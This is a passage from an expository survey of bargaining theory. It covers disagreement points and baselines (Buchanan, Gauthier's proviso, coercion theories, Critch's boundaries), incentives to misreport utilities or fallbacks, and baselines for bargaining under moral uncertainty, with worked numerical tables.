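Buchanan gives no special status to keeping what one produces. If B could grow 3 units but steal 5, he would not promise to respect property merely in return for keeping his own crop. A would first have to give him some goods or land. If one side is much stronger, the agreement may even be a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong in exchange for keeping a little more than they could in anarchy. Buchanan uses this to explain how rights could arise among unequal people, and he denies that starting from the status quo amounts to defending it.

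The natural distribution still matters after the contract. Suppose the contract gives A 15 and B 7. If A comes to believe that anarchy would now give each of them 6, he may accept a change to 13 and 9 to make his position more secure. An equal split of the surplus over the new fallback would give them 11 each, so A concedes half of what that split would require. B would also lose by returning to anarchy, though only 1 unit compared with A's 9, so if his only means of pressure is to bring anarchy back, he is making a threat he would rather not carry out. An equilibrium baseline therefore doesn't keep such threats out of later renegotiations.

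### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both Buchanan's starting point, which is (1,1) in the burn game, and Harsanyi's, which is the threat point (−1,−5). He instead requires a disagreement point, which he calls the "initial bargaining position", in which nobody has taken advantage of anyone else.

Gauthier's condition comes from John Locke, who held that people may claim land and other resources if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier adapts Robert Nozick's reading of this Lockean proviso. His version forbids people from making others worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves, so they may not do it to better their own situation.

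To decide whether Alice has worsened Bob's situation, Gauthier compares it with what Bob could expect in her absence. She makes him worse off if she pushes him into a river, but not if she finds him drowning and walks past, because he would also have drowned without her. She may also dump waste in the river and kill the fish that Bob catches downstream, because she would dump it there even if nobody lived downstream and so gains nothing from his presence. Rawls's drummer likewise doesn't violate the proviso, because he gains nothing from Luke's being there to hear him. The proviso therefore doesn't exclude every starting point that Rawls would reject.

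Gauthier illustrates the need for the proviso with a story about masters and slaves. The masters rule by force, which uses up resources, and one of them suggests a bargain in which the masters give up their whips and the slaves keep working voluntarily. Both groups expect to gain, but once the masters have disarmed, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving them. An example with numbers that are not Gauthier's shows why. Without force, one master and one slave can produce 15 together, and they split the surplus equally.

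| | Master | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 5 | 5 |
| Slavery | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement with slavery as the fallback | 11 | 4 |
| Agreement with no interaction as the fallback | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The slave accepts 4 because the alternative is 1, but after the master disarms, the slave can leave and get 5. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier on someone whose goods another person has seized before proposing a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

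This supports only part of the proviso. If the two could produce 19 together, the agreement based on slavery would give the master 13 and the slave 6. The former slave would do better by staying than by leaving, even though the terms would still reflect the earlier coercion. The story shows that voluntary cooperation can't leave anyone worse off than no interaction, but not that the parties should measure their gains from that baseline.

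### Does it pay to refuse unfair terms?

Gauthier needs his argument about dispositions to reach the stronger conclusion. Koons (1994) reconstructs this argument in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*. It assumes that people can choose to become trustworthy and that others have a reasonable chance of detecting this choice. Trustworthy people then get more opportunities to cooperate, so becoming trustworthy can benefit them.

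But a trustworthy person must also decide which agreements to accept. A broadly compliant person joins any scheme that is better than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant person joins only if the scheme offers at least a fair share. Alice has a reason to offer Bob very little if he is broadly compliant, but she gains nothing by trying to exploit him if he is narrowly compliant. Gauthier concludes that narrow compliance is rational, and he includes the proviso in his account of fair terms.

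Koons reports an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that each person would rather leave it to others to refuse unfair terms, because refusing discourages exploitation for everyone but only the person who refuses loses by it. Koons builds a game in which three people can each be narrow, broad or unjust. An unjust person insists on an unfairly large share. The table gives the payoffs in the same order as the players in the first column. Narrow people will deal with broad ones in the middle column but refuse to in the last.

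| Players | Narrow people accept broad ones | Narrow people refuse broad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, narrow, narrow | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Broad, narrow, narrow | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Narrow, narrow, unjust | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Broad, narrow, unjust | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |
| Broad, broad, unjust | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Broad, unjust, unjust | 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |

In the middle column, a narrow person never loses by becoming broad, and gains if one of the other two is narrow and one is unjust. But once two people are broad, the third can get 6 instead of 5 by becoming unjust. Changes that are reasonable for each person can therefore undermine the protection everyone had.

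Koons proposes that narrow people cooperate only with others who are narrow in the same sense, which excludes anyone who deals with exploiters or with people who tolerate them. Under this rule, if everyone starts out narrow, a person who becomes broad falls from 5 to 0. However, the last row is also stable, because the broad person gets 1 and would get 0 by refusing alone. The remedy therefore gives people a reason to maintain fair terms where most already insist on them, but it does not give a lone slave a reason to start refusing.

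### Why this standard of fairness?

Koons's remedy works for any standard of fairness that enough people share. People may all refuse terms that fall short of Gauthier's standard, or of one based on relative strength. Everyone would rather agree on either standard than disagree, although they may prefer different ones. Koons adds that people tend to settle on a standard that is simple or already established, however arbitrary.

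One argument for the proviso is that a standard based on strength encourages people to arm. In Koons's illustration, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other. If the standard rewards strength, a lone predator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so both become predators and get 2 each. Under the proviso, predation does not improve anyone's share, so both have a reason to stop.

Koons replies that a standard can reward strength without rewarding investment in weapons. The parties could ask how each would fare in an imaginary state of anarchy with only their natural abilities. A strong person would still get more than a weak one, but nobody would gain by buying a gun. The waste of arming is therefore an objection to Buchanan's starting point more than to rewarding strength. Koons's alternative is hard to apply, however, because someone would have to estimate how a fight would go if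 the parties lacked the weapons and training they actually have.

Weaker people can also defend themselves by forming coalitions. Suppose one person is strong but unproductive, and two others are weaker but productive. If the strong person's terms leave the other two worse off than they would be without her, they can join forces and confine her. Koons takes this as a reason to prevent anyone from claiming so much that the others would do better by excluding that person, but not as a reason to adopt the proviso.

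People can also form coalitions against a weaker party. In another of Koons's examples, the fair outcome gives three people 2 each if they bargain as individuals. If two of them first form a permanent bloc, they can secure 1 each without the third, and the same method now recommends 3 for each of them and 1.5 for the third. The third person would get 0 with no interaction, so the bloc has not made her worse off by Gauthier's test, but she still gets less because the others have organised against her. Koons argues that such differences shrink as a society grows, because each additional person contributes less and shares approach those in a competitive market, but he warns that coalitions may prevent this.

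### What do the strong gain by agreeing?

In the master and slave example, the agreement under the proviso gives the master 7.5, while slavery gives him 8. If he expects to keep his power, he has no self-interested reason to accept the agreement. The slave will not keep working for 4 after the master disarms. They could still agree on 9 for the master and 6 for the slave, which gives the master more than slavery and the slave more than leaving. This is similar to Buchanan's payment to a predator, since the former slave gives up 1.5 of the share he would get under the proviso to persuade the master to stop coercing him.

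Gauthier could reply that a slave who was determined enough would refuse those terms too. But by refusing, the slave would stay at 1 when he could have had 6, so his refusal is a threat by the counterfactual test. The master can also be determined, and the payoffs don't show which of them will give way.

Gauthier also argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology. Buchanan's example partly supports this, since A gives up part of his share when he thinks the balance of strength has changed. But this argument gives a master a reason to compromise only if he expects to become weaker, and it doesn't explain why a secure master should give up his whole advantage.

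Critics can therefore say that the proviso contains a moral premise that does not follow from self-interest. Gauthier also appeals to the equal rationality of persons, which he takes as the basis of an impartial morality. The master and the slave may be equally rational, but it does not follow that they should bargain as if they were equally powerful. In Barry's terms, the argument here moves from mutual advantage to impartiality. Someone who already accepts impartiality may still find the proviso attractive, but not because everyone would benefit from accepting it.

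Gauthier also uses the proviso to derive the rights to person and property that people bring to the bargain. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that this derivation fails for property, and that the proviso gives people extensive liberties to use physical things but few rights against interference. Alice might then be free to farm a field but have no right to keep Bob off it. If so, her fallback does not include secure ownership of the field, and the proviso leaves open much of what each side brings to the bargain.

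### Threats, offers and what counts as worse

"Worse" also has to be defined relative to a baseline. The same problem arises in the philosophical literature on coercion, which largely follows Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it may be an offer from a company that sells a life-saving drug. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other person worse off than the baseline.

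Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what people predict or what they may rightly demand. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave regularly proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does what he asks. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, since he would otherwise be beaten, but a threat if the baseline is what he may rightly demand, since the owner should not beat him at all.

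A third baseline compares the result of refusing with what would happen without the proposer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's similar "subtraction baseline". Frankfurt objects to using the expected course of events as the baseline because a shopkeeper who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. The three baselines classify the following proposals differently.

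| Proposal | What would normally happen | What morality requires | What would happen without the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and I will skip today's beating | offer | threat | threat |
| Pay the new, higher price or go without | threat | offer | offer |
| Pay me everything you own or I will let you drown | depends on local custom | threat, if there is a duty to rescue | offer |

Gauthier's proviso uses the third baseline, so it allows the rescuer to demand a fortune. People who find this wrong probably believe that there is a duty to help. Adding that duty makes the baseline a moral one, but then the theory needs an account of people's duties before the bargaining starts.

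When the predictive and moral baselines differ, Nozick chose the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would make an electric company's threat to cut off non-payers coercive, because a customer would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be, often by violating a right. He adds that a threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable alternative to giving in. He also accepts that different baselines suit different questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out.

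David Zimmerman tries to identify coercive offers without a full theory of rights. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a job at a wage that barely keeps him alive. The islander is better off with the job than without it, but the employer has prevented him from building a boat and leaving for the mainland. Zimmerman compares the offer with what the islander could have had without this interference, and concludes that it may be coercive. A bargaining rule based on this comparison would replace the islander's present fallback with the life he could have led on the mainland. If a storm had stranded him instead, the rule would leave his fallback unchanged, because the employer would only be exploiting a weakness that the storm had caused.

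Joan McGregor thinks the origin of the weakness matters less. In her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence and its own control over some serious harm. The stranded islander could then be coerced even if no one had done anything wrong before. Removing the effects of past wrongs, as Gauthier proposes, would not be enough to free such a bargain of coercion.

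### Boundaries as a baseline

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) proposes a different way to choose the fallback. He argues that a fixed disagreement point makes sense only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. If a negotiator makes an unacceptable threat, the other side may call the police instead of leaving, so the payoffs after a breakdown depend on how the parties behaved. People can rely on a fixed fallback when they have a safe place to return to, often their home. Norms against threats and interference help keep that place safe.

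Critch uses "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, such as skin, a garden fence or a national border. He suggests finding the fallback by asking which protections already exist when the parties start to negotiate. In the dam example used to explain ROSE, Bob could still irrigate his own field if negotiations broke down, but flooding Alice's cellar would cross her boundary, so the fallback would give Alice 0 and Bob 5.

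Critch presents the idea as a research proposal and gives no rule for calculating the fallback. The main uncertainty is which boundaries count. If they are the protections people actually have, they include walls built on stolen land and borders that an army has just moved. The fallback then resembles Buchanan's natural distribution. If only legitimate boundaries count, someone must first decide which ones are legitimate, as with any moral baseline.

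Some effects, such as the noise from Luke and Matthew's music, cross boundaries even when everyone stays on their own side, so one still has to decide whether noise that reaches a neighbor violates a boundary. Boundaries also don't determine what people owe each other across them. The islander's employer could respect every boundary on the island and still offer a very low wage to someone with nowhere else to go.

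A commenter on Critch's essay suggests that bargaining could happen at several levels. The parties would first negotiate while respecting each other's boundaries. If that failed, they could escalate the conflict and bargain again with less protection. Each protected fallback would then depend on a less protected one, and a party that expected to do well after escalation would have a reason to let the first talks fail.

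## Who gains by misreporting their utilities or their attitude to risk?

A bargaining rule requires information about how each party values the disagreement point and every possible agreement. The theories described so far mostly take this information as given. But an arbitrator usually has to ask the parties for it, and they know that their answers will affect what they get. They may misstate how much risk they would tolerate, which goods they like, or how well they would do without a deal.

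### Why attitudes to risk affect a certain outcome

Suppose Alice and Bob divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they disagree. Alice is risk-neutral, so her utility is her share x. Bob is risk-averse, and his utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x). As in Myerson's rupee example, the Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x), which gives Alice 2/3 and Bob 1/3.

Risk aversion reduces Bob's share even though the agreement itself involves no gamble, because his utility function also describes how he weighs a larger share against a breakdown. Starting from an equal split, Alice would accept a breakdown risk of about 2% to get an extra 0.01, but Bob would accept only about 1%. The risk a person would accept for a small extra amount is proportional to u′/u, the slope of their utility function divided by its height above the disagreement utility. The Nash solution is the division at which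 this ratio is the same for both people. Here that division gives Alice 2/3 and Bob 1/3, and the ratio is 1.5 for each.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that if a more risk-averse person takes Bob's place, Alice does better under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate this general theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. A person is more risk-averse than Bob if their utility function is a concave transformation of his, so it flattens out faster as the share grows. This lowers u′/u at the old agreement, which makes the new bargainer less willing than Alice to risk a breakdown, so the Nash solution gives him a smaller share. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that Nielsen extended the finding to more than two parties in 1984. A more risk-averse player also gets a smaller share in Rasmusen's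 model of toughness.

However, only some kinds of risk aversion weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon show that under the Nash solution, a bargainer is weakened by aversion to gambles that include a breakdown or other bad outcomes. Suppose Bob's utility rises in a straight line up to a share of 0.05 and follows a rescaled square-root curve from there. He makes the same choices as before among gambles whose prizes are all at least 0.05, but he is less afraid of ending up with nothing. He now gets about 0.38 instead of 0.33. Rausser and Simon also prove that for any bargainer and any sufficiently small threshold, there is another bargainer who is more risk-averse about all outcomes above the threshold and still gets more from every opponent.

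### When risk aversion is an advantage

The theorem assumes that the outcome of each agreement is certain. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can help a party that might end up worse off under an agreement than without one. The other side then has to offer better terms to compensate for the risk.

For example, suppose Bob can take over a venture from Alice in return for a fixed payment. The venture will earn either 200 or nothing, with equal probability, and Bob has savings of 100. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash solution sets the payment at 50. If Bob's utility is instead the square root of his final wealth, the payment falls to about 40, because he would lose money if the venture failed. With that same utility, he would pay about 52 if the venture were certain to earn 100.

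A risk-neutral Bob would therefore gain about 10 on average by pretending to be risk-averse about the uncertain venture. Osborne found a similar incentive in a war of attrition with incomplete information, where a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than he is. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) tested a division like the one in the example, where one player received a fixed payment and the other received whatever was left of an uncertain sum. The players who bore the risk earned a premium for it, but disagreements became more common.

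The usual result also depends on expected-utility theory. Volij and Winter (2000), in *On Risk Aversion And Bargaining Outcomes*, instead use Yaari's dual theory, in which people distort probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Under this theory, risk aversion affects the bargain only if the outcome is random, which happens when the players like risk. In that case, a player who becomes more risk-averse gets a larger share.

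### Why each side would claim to be risk-neutral

When Alice and Bob divide the unit with certainty, Bob can gain by hiding his risk aversion. The table gives the Nash solution for different reports.

| Alice reports | Bob reports | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Square root | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear | Linear | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Square root | Square root | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Square root | Linear | 1/3 | 2/3 |

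Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved that reporting linear utility is a dominant strategy for both Alice and Bob, meaning that it is best for each of them whatever the other reports. Both therefore claim to be risk-neutral, and they divide the good equally.

Their result assumes that two risk-averse people are dividing one good under the Nash solution and that neither may claim to like risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) also describes Yakar Kannai's 1977 result for several goods, which assumes that everyone knows which bundles each person prefers, so people can misreport only their attitude to risk. Each person then reports the least risk-averse utility function that fits their known preferences.

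A linear report is safe because the Nash solution guarantees each party at least half of the highest utility they report, if both get 0 without a deal. Let the solution give Alice v and the other party w. The feasible set lies on or below the line from (2v, 0) to (0, 2w), which touches the curve of constant product at the solution, so Alice can get at most 2v from any feasible outcome. Her utility v is therefore at least half of her highest reported utility, and if her report is linear, she gets at least half of the good.

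Gómez argues that someone willing to lie has no reason to claim only risk-averse or risk-neutral preferences, at least when no arbitrator limits the reports. He therefore also lets people claim to like risk. If the reports make the feasible set non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. No dominant strategy remains, and there are many equilibria. An efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome whenever each person values it at least as much as the coin toss.

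Gómez illustrates this with two goods, but his example works like dividing the single unit between Alice and Bob. The coin toss is worth 1/2 to each of them in utility. Bob gets that much from a share of 1/4, so his share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Honest reports would give him 1/3. When nobody may claim to like risk, he gets 1/2, the top of this range. Gómez points out that the restriction helps the more risk-averse person, who has more room to lie.

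Moving first is now an advantage. If Alice can commit to a report under which she needs a share of 3/4 to get half of her maximum utility, the Nash solution must give her at least that share, and Bob can do no better than accept 1/4. Both parties may also claim so much that the outcome is decided by the coin toss, which wastes part of the gain. Alice values the toss as much as a guaranteed share of 1/2, but Bob values it only as much as a guaranteed 1/4, so both would prefer a division that gives Alice 5/8 and Bob 3/8.

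### When people can also lie about their tastes

With several goods, Alice might claim to care about one just to get something in return for giving it up. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered two people who may report any concave, increasing utility function, along with a rule for breaking ties. He proved that, for a class of bargaining solutions that includes those of Nash and Kalai and Smorodinsky, some of the equilibrium outcomes are those of a market in which both people have the same income. In this market, each person starts with half of every good and trades at market prices, and nobody can buy more of a good than exists.

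Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 12 apples and 12 pears. At any prices, Alice likes to spend two thirds of her income on apples, and Bob likes to spend two thirds of his on pears. In the market, apples and pears have the same price, so Alice buys 8 apples and 4 pears and Bob buys 4 apples and 8 pears.

They can reach the same outcome if both claim to value every piece of fruit equally and propose this division as the tie-breaker. Alice cannot gain by changing her report. Bob's report guarantees him half of his maximum reported utility, which is at least 12 pieces of fruit. That leaves at most 12 for Alice, and the 12 she likes best are 8 apples and 4 pears. Bob cannot gain by changing his report either, for the same reason. Their true attitudes to risk no longer matter, because people's choices in the market depend only on which bundles they prefer.

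This result is weaker than Crawford and Varian's. Market outcomes are equilibria, but nobody has a dominant strategy, because each person's best report depends on the other's. With two people, every equilibrium in which both report linear utilities leads to a market outcome. But Gómez notes that Sobel also found equilibria with nonlinear reports, so the parties need not reach a market outcome.

Kıbrıs extends the analysis to people who start with different endowments and fall back on them if they disagree. His results cover every bargaining rule that is efficient and individually rational with respect to the reports. With more than two people, linear equilibria still lead to market outcomes if everyone strictly prefers having some of each good to having none of one. For public goods, the counterpart of a market outcome is a Lindahl allocation, in which personal prices lead everyone to want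 the same amount of the good. Without the same assumption about preferences, even two people can reach an equilibrium from which both could be made better off. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows that market outcomes are also equilibria when a rule rescales people's utilities and adds them.

### Lying about the fallback

A party can describe its tastes and attitude to risk honestly and still lie about what it would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide 100 with transferable utility, and their true fallbacks are 20 and 30. Under the formula from the first section, Alice receives (100 + d1 − d2)/2. If the arbitrator believes her, she gains half a unit for each unit by which she overstates her fallback. If the two claims add up to more than 100, the arbitrator finds no surplus to divide and both people get their true fallbacks.

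| Alice claims | Bob claims | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

If Bob is honest, Alice's best claim is 70. If she claimed 71, there would be no deal, and she would lose 50. So her best claim depends on his, whereas in Crawford and Varian's game she could claim to be risk-neutral without knowing his report.

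Any two claims that add up to 100 are in equilibrium if neither is below the claimant's true fallback, and each person then receives what they claimed. The parties are in effect playing the Nash demand game. The rule for splitting the surplus no longer determines the division, and Alice can end up with anything from 20 to 70.

A player can also gain by understating how much carrying out a threat would hurt them. In the burn game, Alice gets 6 when everyone knows that burning would leave her with −1. If she persuaded Bob and the arbitrator that it would leave her with 1, the coco value would give her 7, just as it would if her claim were true.

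### Honest, efficient and voluntary bargains

Usually neither side knows how far it can exaggerate. Suppose a seller's fallback is to keep an item, whose value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer's value is independent and has the same distribution. Each knows only their own value. Both report a value, and if the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two reports. In one equilibrium, a seller with value c reports 25 + 2c/3 and a buyer with value v reports 25/3 + 2v/3.

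If the item is worth 30 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, the seller claims 45 and the buyer claims about 41.7, so they do not trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 20. In general, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. This happens 28% of the time, while trade would be worthwhile 50% of the time. They lose about 16% of the possible gains.

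A cleverer rule cannot solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with the coco value, concerns a risk-neutral buyer and seller with independent private values whose possible ranges overlap. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
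- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.

An arbitrator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, since neither side could then improve its own price by misreporting. But someone would have to cover the difference between the two prices, which equals the entire gain from trade. With values between 0 and 100, the subsidy averages about 16.7 per pair, including pairs that do not trade, and no procedure that meets the other three conditions needs a smaller subsidy.

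The conflict disappears if trade is certain to be worthwhile. If the seller's value is never above 40 and the buyer's is never below 60, a fixed price of 50 satisfies all four conditions. Otherwise the parties must accept some missed trades, find a subsidy or let someone compel them to take part.

Parties have no reason to lie about their fallbacks if the procedure stipulates a baseline instead of asking for them, but a party whose real fallback is better than the proposed agreement will refuse unless someone can enforce it. Parties also have no reason to lie about their favourite outcomes if a lottery picks one party and carries out its favourite, though this too may leave someone worse off than under their real fallback.

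### Risk aversion in the laboratory

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test whether risk aversion is a disadvantage except when an agreement can turn out worse than disagreement. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that experimenters can test such theories either by designing a game in which differences in risk attitude have no effect or by measuring those attitudes directly. He and his colleagues measured them directly to study how differences between bargainers affect the outcome.

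The results only modestly supported the predictions, including the exception. At the stakes in these experiments, risk aversion may matter less than focal points, divisions that stand out to both sides as natural places to agree.

Earlier experiments, which Roth also describes, show how large focal-point effects can be. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. If they disagreed, neither won anything. Each player could only win the prize or get nothing, so more tickets were always better, and attitudes to risk could not affect the bargain. Standard theory predicts 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are. When one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, and the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts, agreements clustered around two divisions. One was 50 tickets each, and the other gave 80 to the $5 player and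 20 to the $20 player, so that both could expect to win $4 on average.

Honest players also had trouble convincing their opponents. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes but did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. The $20 player could reasonably suspect that the claim to have only a $5 prize was a ploy, and the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was sincere. When $5 players knew both prizes, they got better terms but reached fewer agreements, which left their average payoff unchanged.

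### Changing preferences instead of lying about them

A party can also make a false claim true. Bob could appoint a risk-neutral negotiator with full authority to decide, or train himself to care less about a breakdown. He would then get half of the unit instead of a third, which is an improvement even by his old preferences. A procedure that rewards honesty would not protect Alice, because Bob's new report would be truthful.

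Changing how much one values the fallback is riskier. Suppose Alice's fallback was worth 20 to her, but she grows fonder of independence and now values it at 60. If Bob's fallback is 30, her payoff from an agreement rises from 45 to 65. But if his fallback turns out to be 45, the two fallbacks add up to more than 100 and they make no deal. By her old preferences she is left with 20, when she could have had 37.5. If she had only been lying, she could have withdrawn the claim when she saw the talks failing. Because her preferences have changed, she has no wish to, which makes her position more credible but also harder to abandon.

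Whether she has lost anything in that case depends on which preferences we use to judge the result. Alice is content with her 60 under her new preferences. The same question arises in the earlier example of acquiring a taste for burning.

A rule could discourage such changes by using the preferences people had before they expected to bargain. But if Alice had since come to value independence for reasons unrelated to Bob, the rule would still use her old preferences.

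## Which baseline should be used when values, theories or principals are combined?

Moral theories have no fallback if they disagree, and neither do one person's wishes to work and to rest, so whoever combines them by bargaining must stipulate the disagreement point d as a baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as players in a bargaining problem but stress that this is a metaphor. They judge a baseline by whether the resulting rule gives satisfactory advice.

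Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone undecided between theories could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He did not say how the delegates would bargain or vote. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves models the bargaining with the weighted Nash solution. The weights, which earlier represented bargaining strength, are here the person's credences, or degrees of belief, in the theories. If the credences are equal, this is the ordinary Nash solution.

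### Four baselines for one decision

Suppose a trustee has to rebuild an old sea wall for Alice and Bob. They can be two people on whose behalf the trustee acts, or imaginary representatives of two theories that the trustee finds equally credible. Plan X gives them (10,0), plan Y gives (0,10), and plan Z gives (7,7). The trustee can also use a lottery between plans. There are four obvious candidates for d:

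- The random-dictator point comes from the lottery over the parties' favourites described earlier. Greaves adopts this baseline, with each theory's chance equal to the person's credence in it. Here it is (5,5).
- The worst outcome combines the lowest payoff that each party could get from the available plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the anti-utopia point. Here it is (0,0), although no plan gives both parties 0.
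- The status quo is what the parties have now. In its present condition, the wall gives them (6,1). Contract theorists such as Buchanan start from existing arrangements because any change has to begin there.
- Inaction is what follows if the trustee does nothing. The wall then collapses, which gives (0,−10). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention doing nothing as a baseline that one cannot work out from the payoffs of the options alone.

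The table shows the Nash solution for each baseline, first with plan Z available and then without it.

| Baseline | d | Solution with Z | Solution without Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | (5,5) | (7,7) | (5,5) |
| Worst outcome | (0,0) | (7,7) | (5,5) |
| Status quo | (6,1) | (7.8,5.2) | (7.5,2.5) |
| Inaction | (0,−10) | (7.1,6.7) | (10,0) |

With Z available, Alice does better when the baseline is the status quo than when it is inaction, although inaction is far worse for Bob. Between X and Z, Bob loses 7/3 of a unit for each unit Alice gains, so the solution depends only on (7/3)d1 − d2, which is 13 for the status quo and 10 for inaction. The collapse would hurt Bob, but Alice would also lose her 6 units.

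The baseline matters less when Z is available because Z is a corner of the frontier. The Nash solution selects Z whenever the line from the baseline d to Z has a slope between 3/7 and 7/3. The slope is 1 from both the random-dictator point and the worst outcome, but 17/7 from inaction, which is just outside the range. Without Z, the frontier is a straight line, and the baseline determines whether Bob gets half of the total or nothing.

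Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive what they can without choosing a baseline, and they note where the choice would change a result.

### When there are only two options

If there are only two options and the parties disagree about which is better, the random-dictator baseline is also the bargaining outcome, because any change to the lottery makes one party worse off. Greaves gives the example of someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the random-dictator baseline, this person would eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the possible wrong is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the worst-outcome baseline gives the same result when there are two theories and two options.

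Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a harder case. Pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save two strangers, and the person deciding has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. Under the lottery, the man would have a one in ten chance of being killed. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, but another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version of their theory that carries out whatever the lottery is most likely to select.

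An inaction baseline avoids randomising here, but it in effect gives a veto to the representative of any theory that ranks inaction first. Not pushing is already the best outcome according to one of the theories, so no alternative can be better according to both. The answer would still be not to push if the credences were reversed, or if the person were 99% sure that pushing was right.

The designer also has to decide how many choices to settle at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny chooses whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which value the combinations as follows.

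| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10,−10) | (9,9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9,−9) | (−10,10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as a single decision, the random-dictator point is (0,0), and the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 according to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious problem that the solution depends on how choices are grouped, because nobody can plan a whole lifetime as one decision and any smaller unit seems arbitrary.

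Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations now, so she should treat them together. This answer does not help her if she learns of the second choice only after making the first.

### Measuring from the worst outcome

The worst outcome may depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who has to choose between four grant applications and is uncertain whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do.

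| Application | All sentient animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and there is no migraine application, the lowest values are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Adding the migraine application lowers the first value to −50 and changes the solution to cash transfers, whose product is 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease. The migraine application therefore changes which of the other three he should fund, even though it is worse than cash transfers on both views.

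Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to take the worst outcome only from options on the Pareto frontier. The migraine research then has no effect. But an option that is terrible for one party can be on the frontier because it is slightly better for the other, and it would still lower the baseline.

A low baseline can also let a theory with very little credence decide the outcome, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the person has 99% credence in Alice's theory and 1% in Bob's. The two options are Alice's favourite, worth (1,0), and Bob's favourite, worth (0,1). With a baseline of (0,0), the Nash solution is a lottery that picks Alice's favourite 99% of the time. With a baseline of (−100,0), the solution picks Bob's favourite for certain, because Alice already gains 100 over the baseline from Bob's favourite, and getting her own would raise that gain by only 1%.

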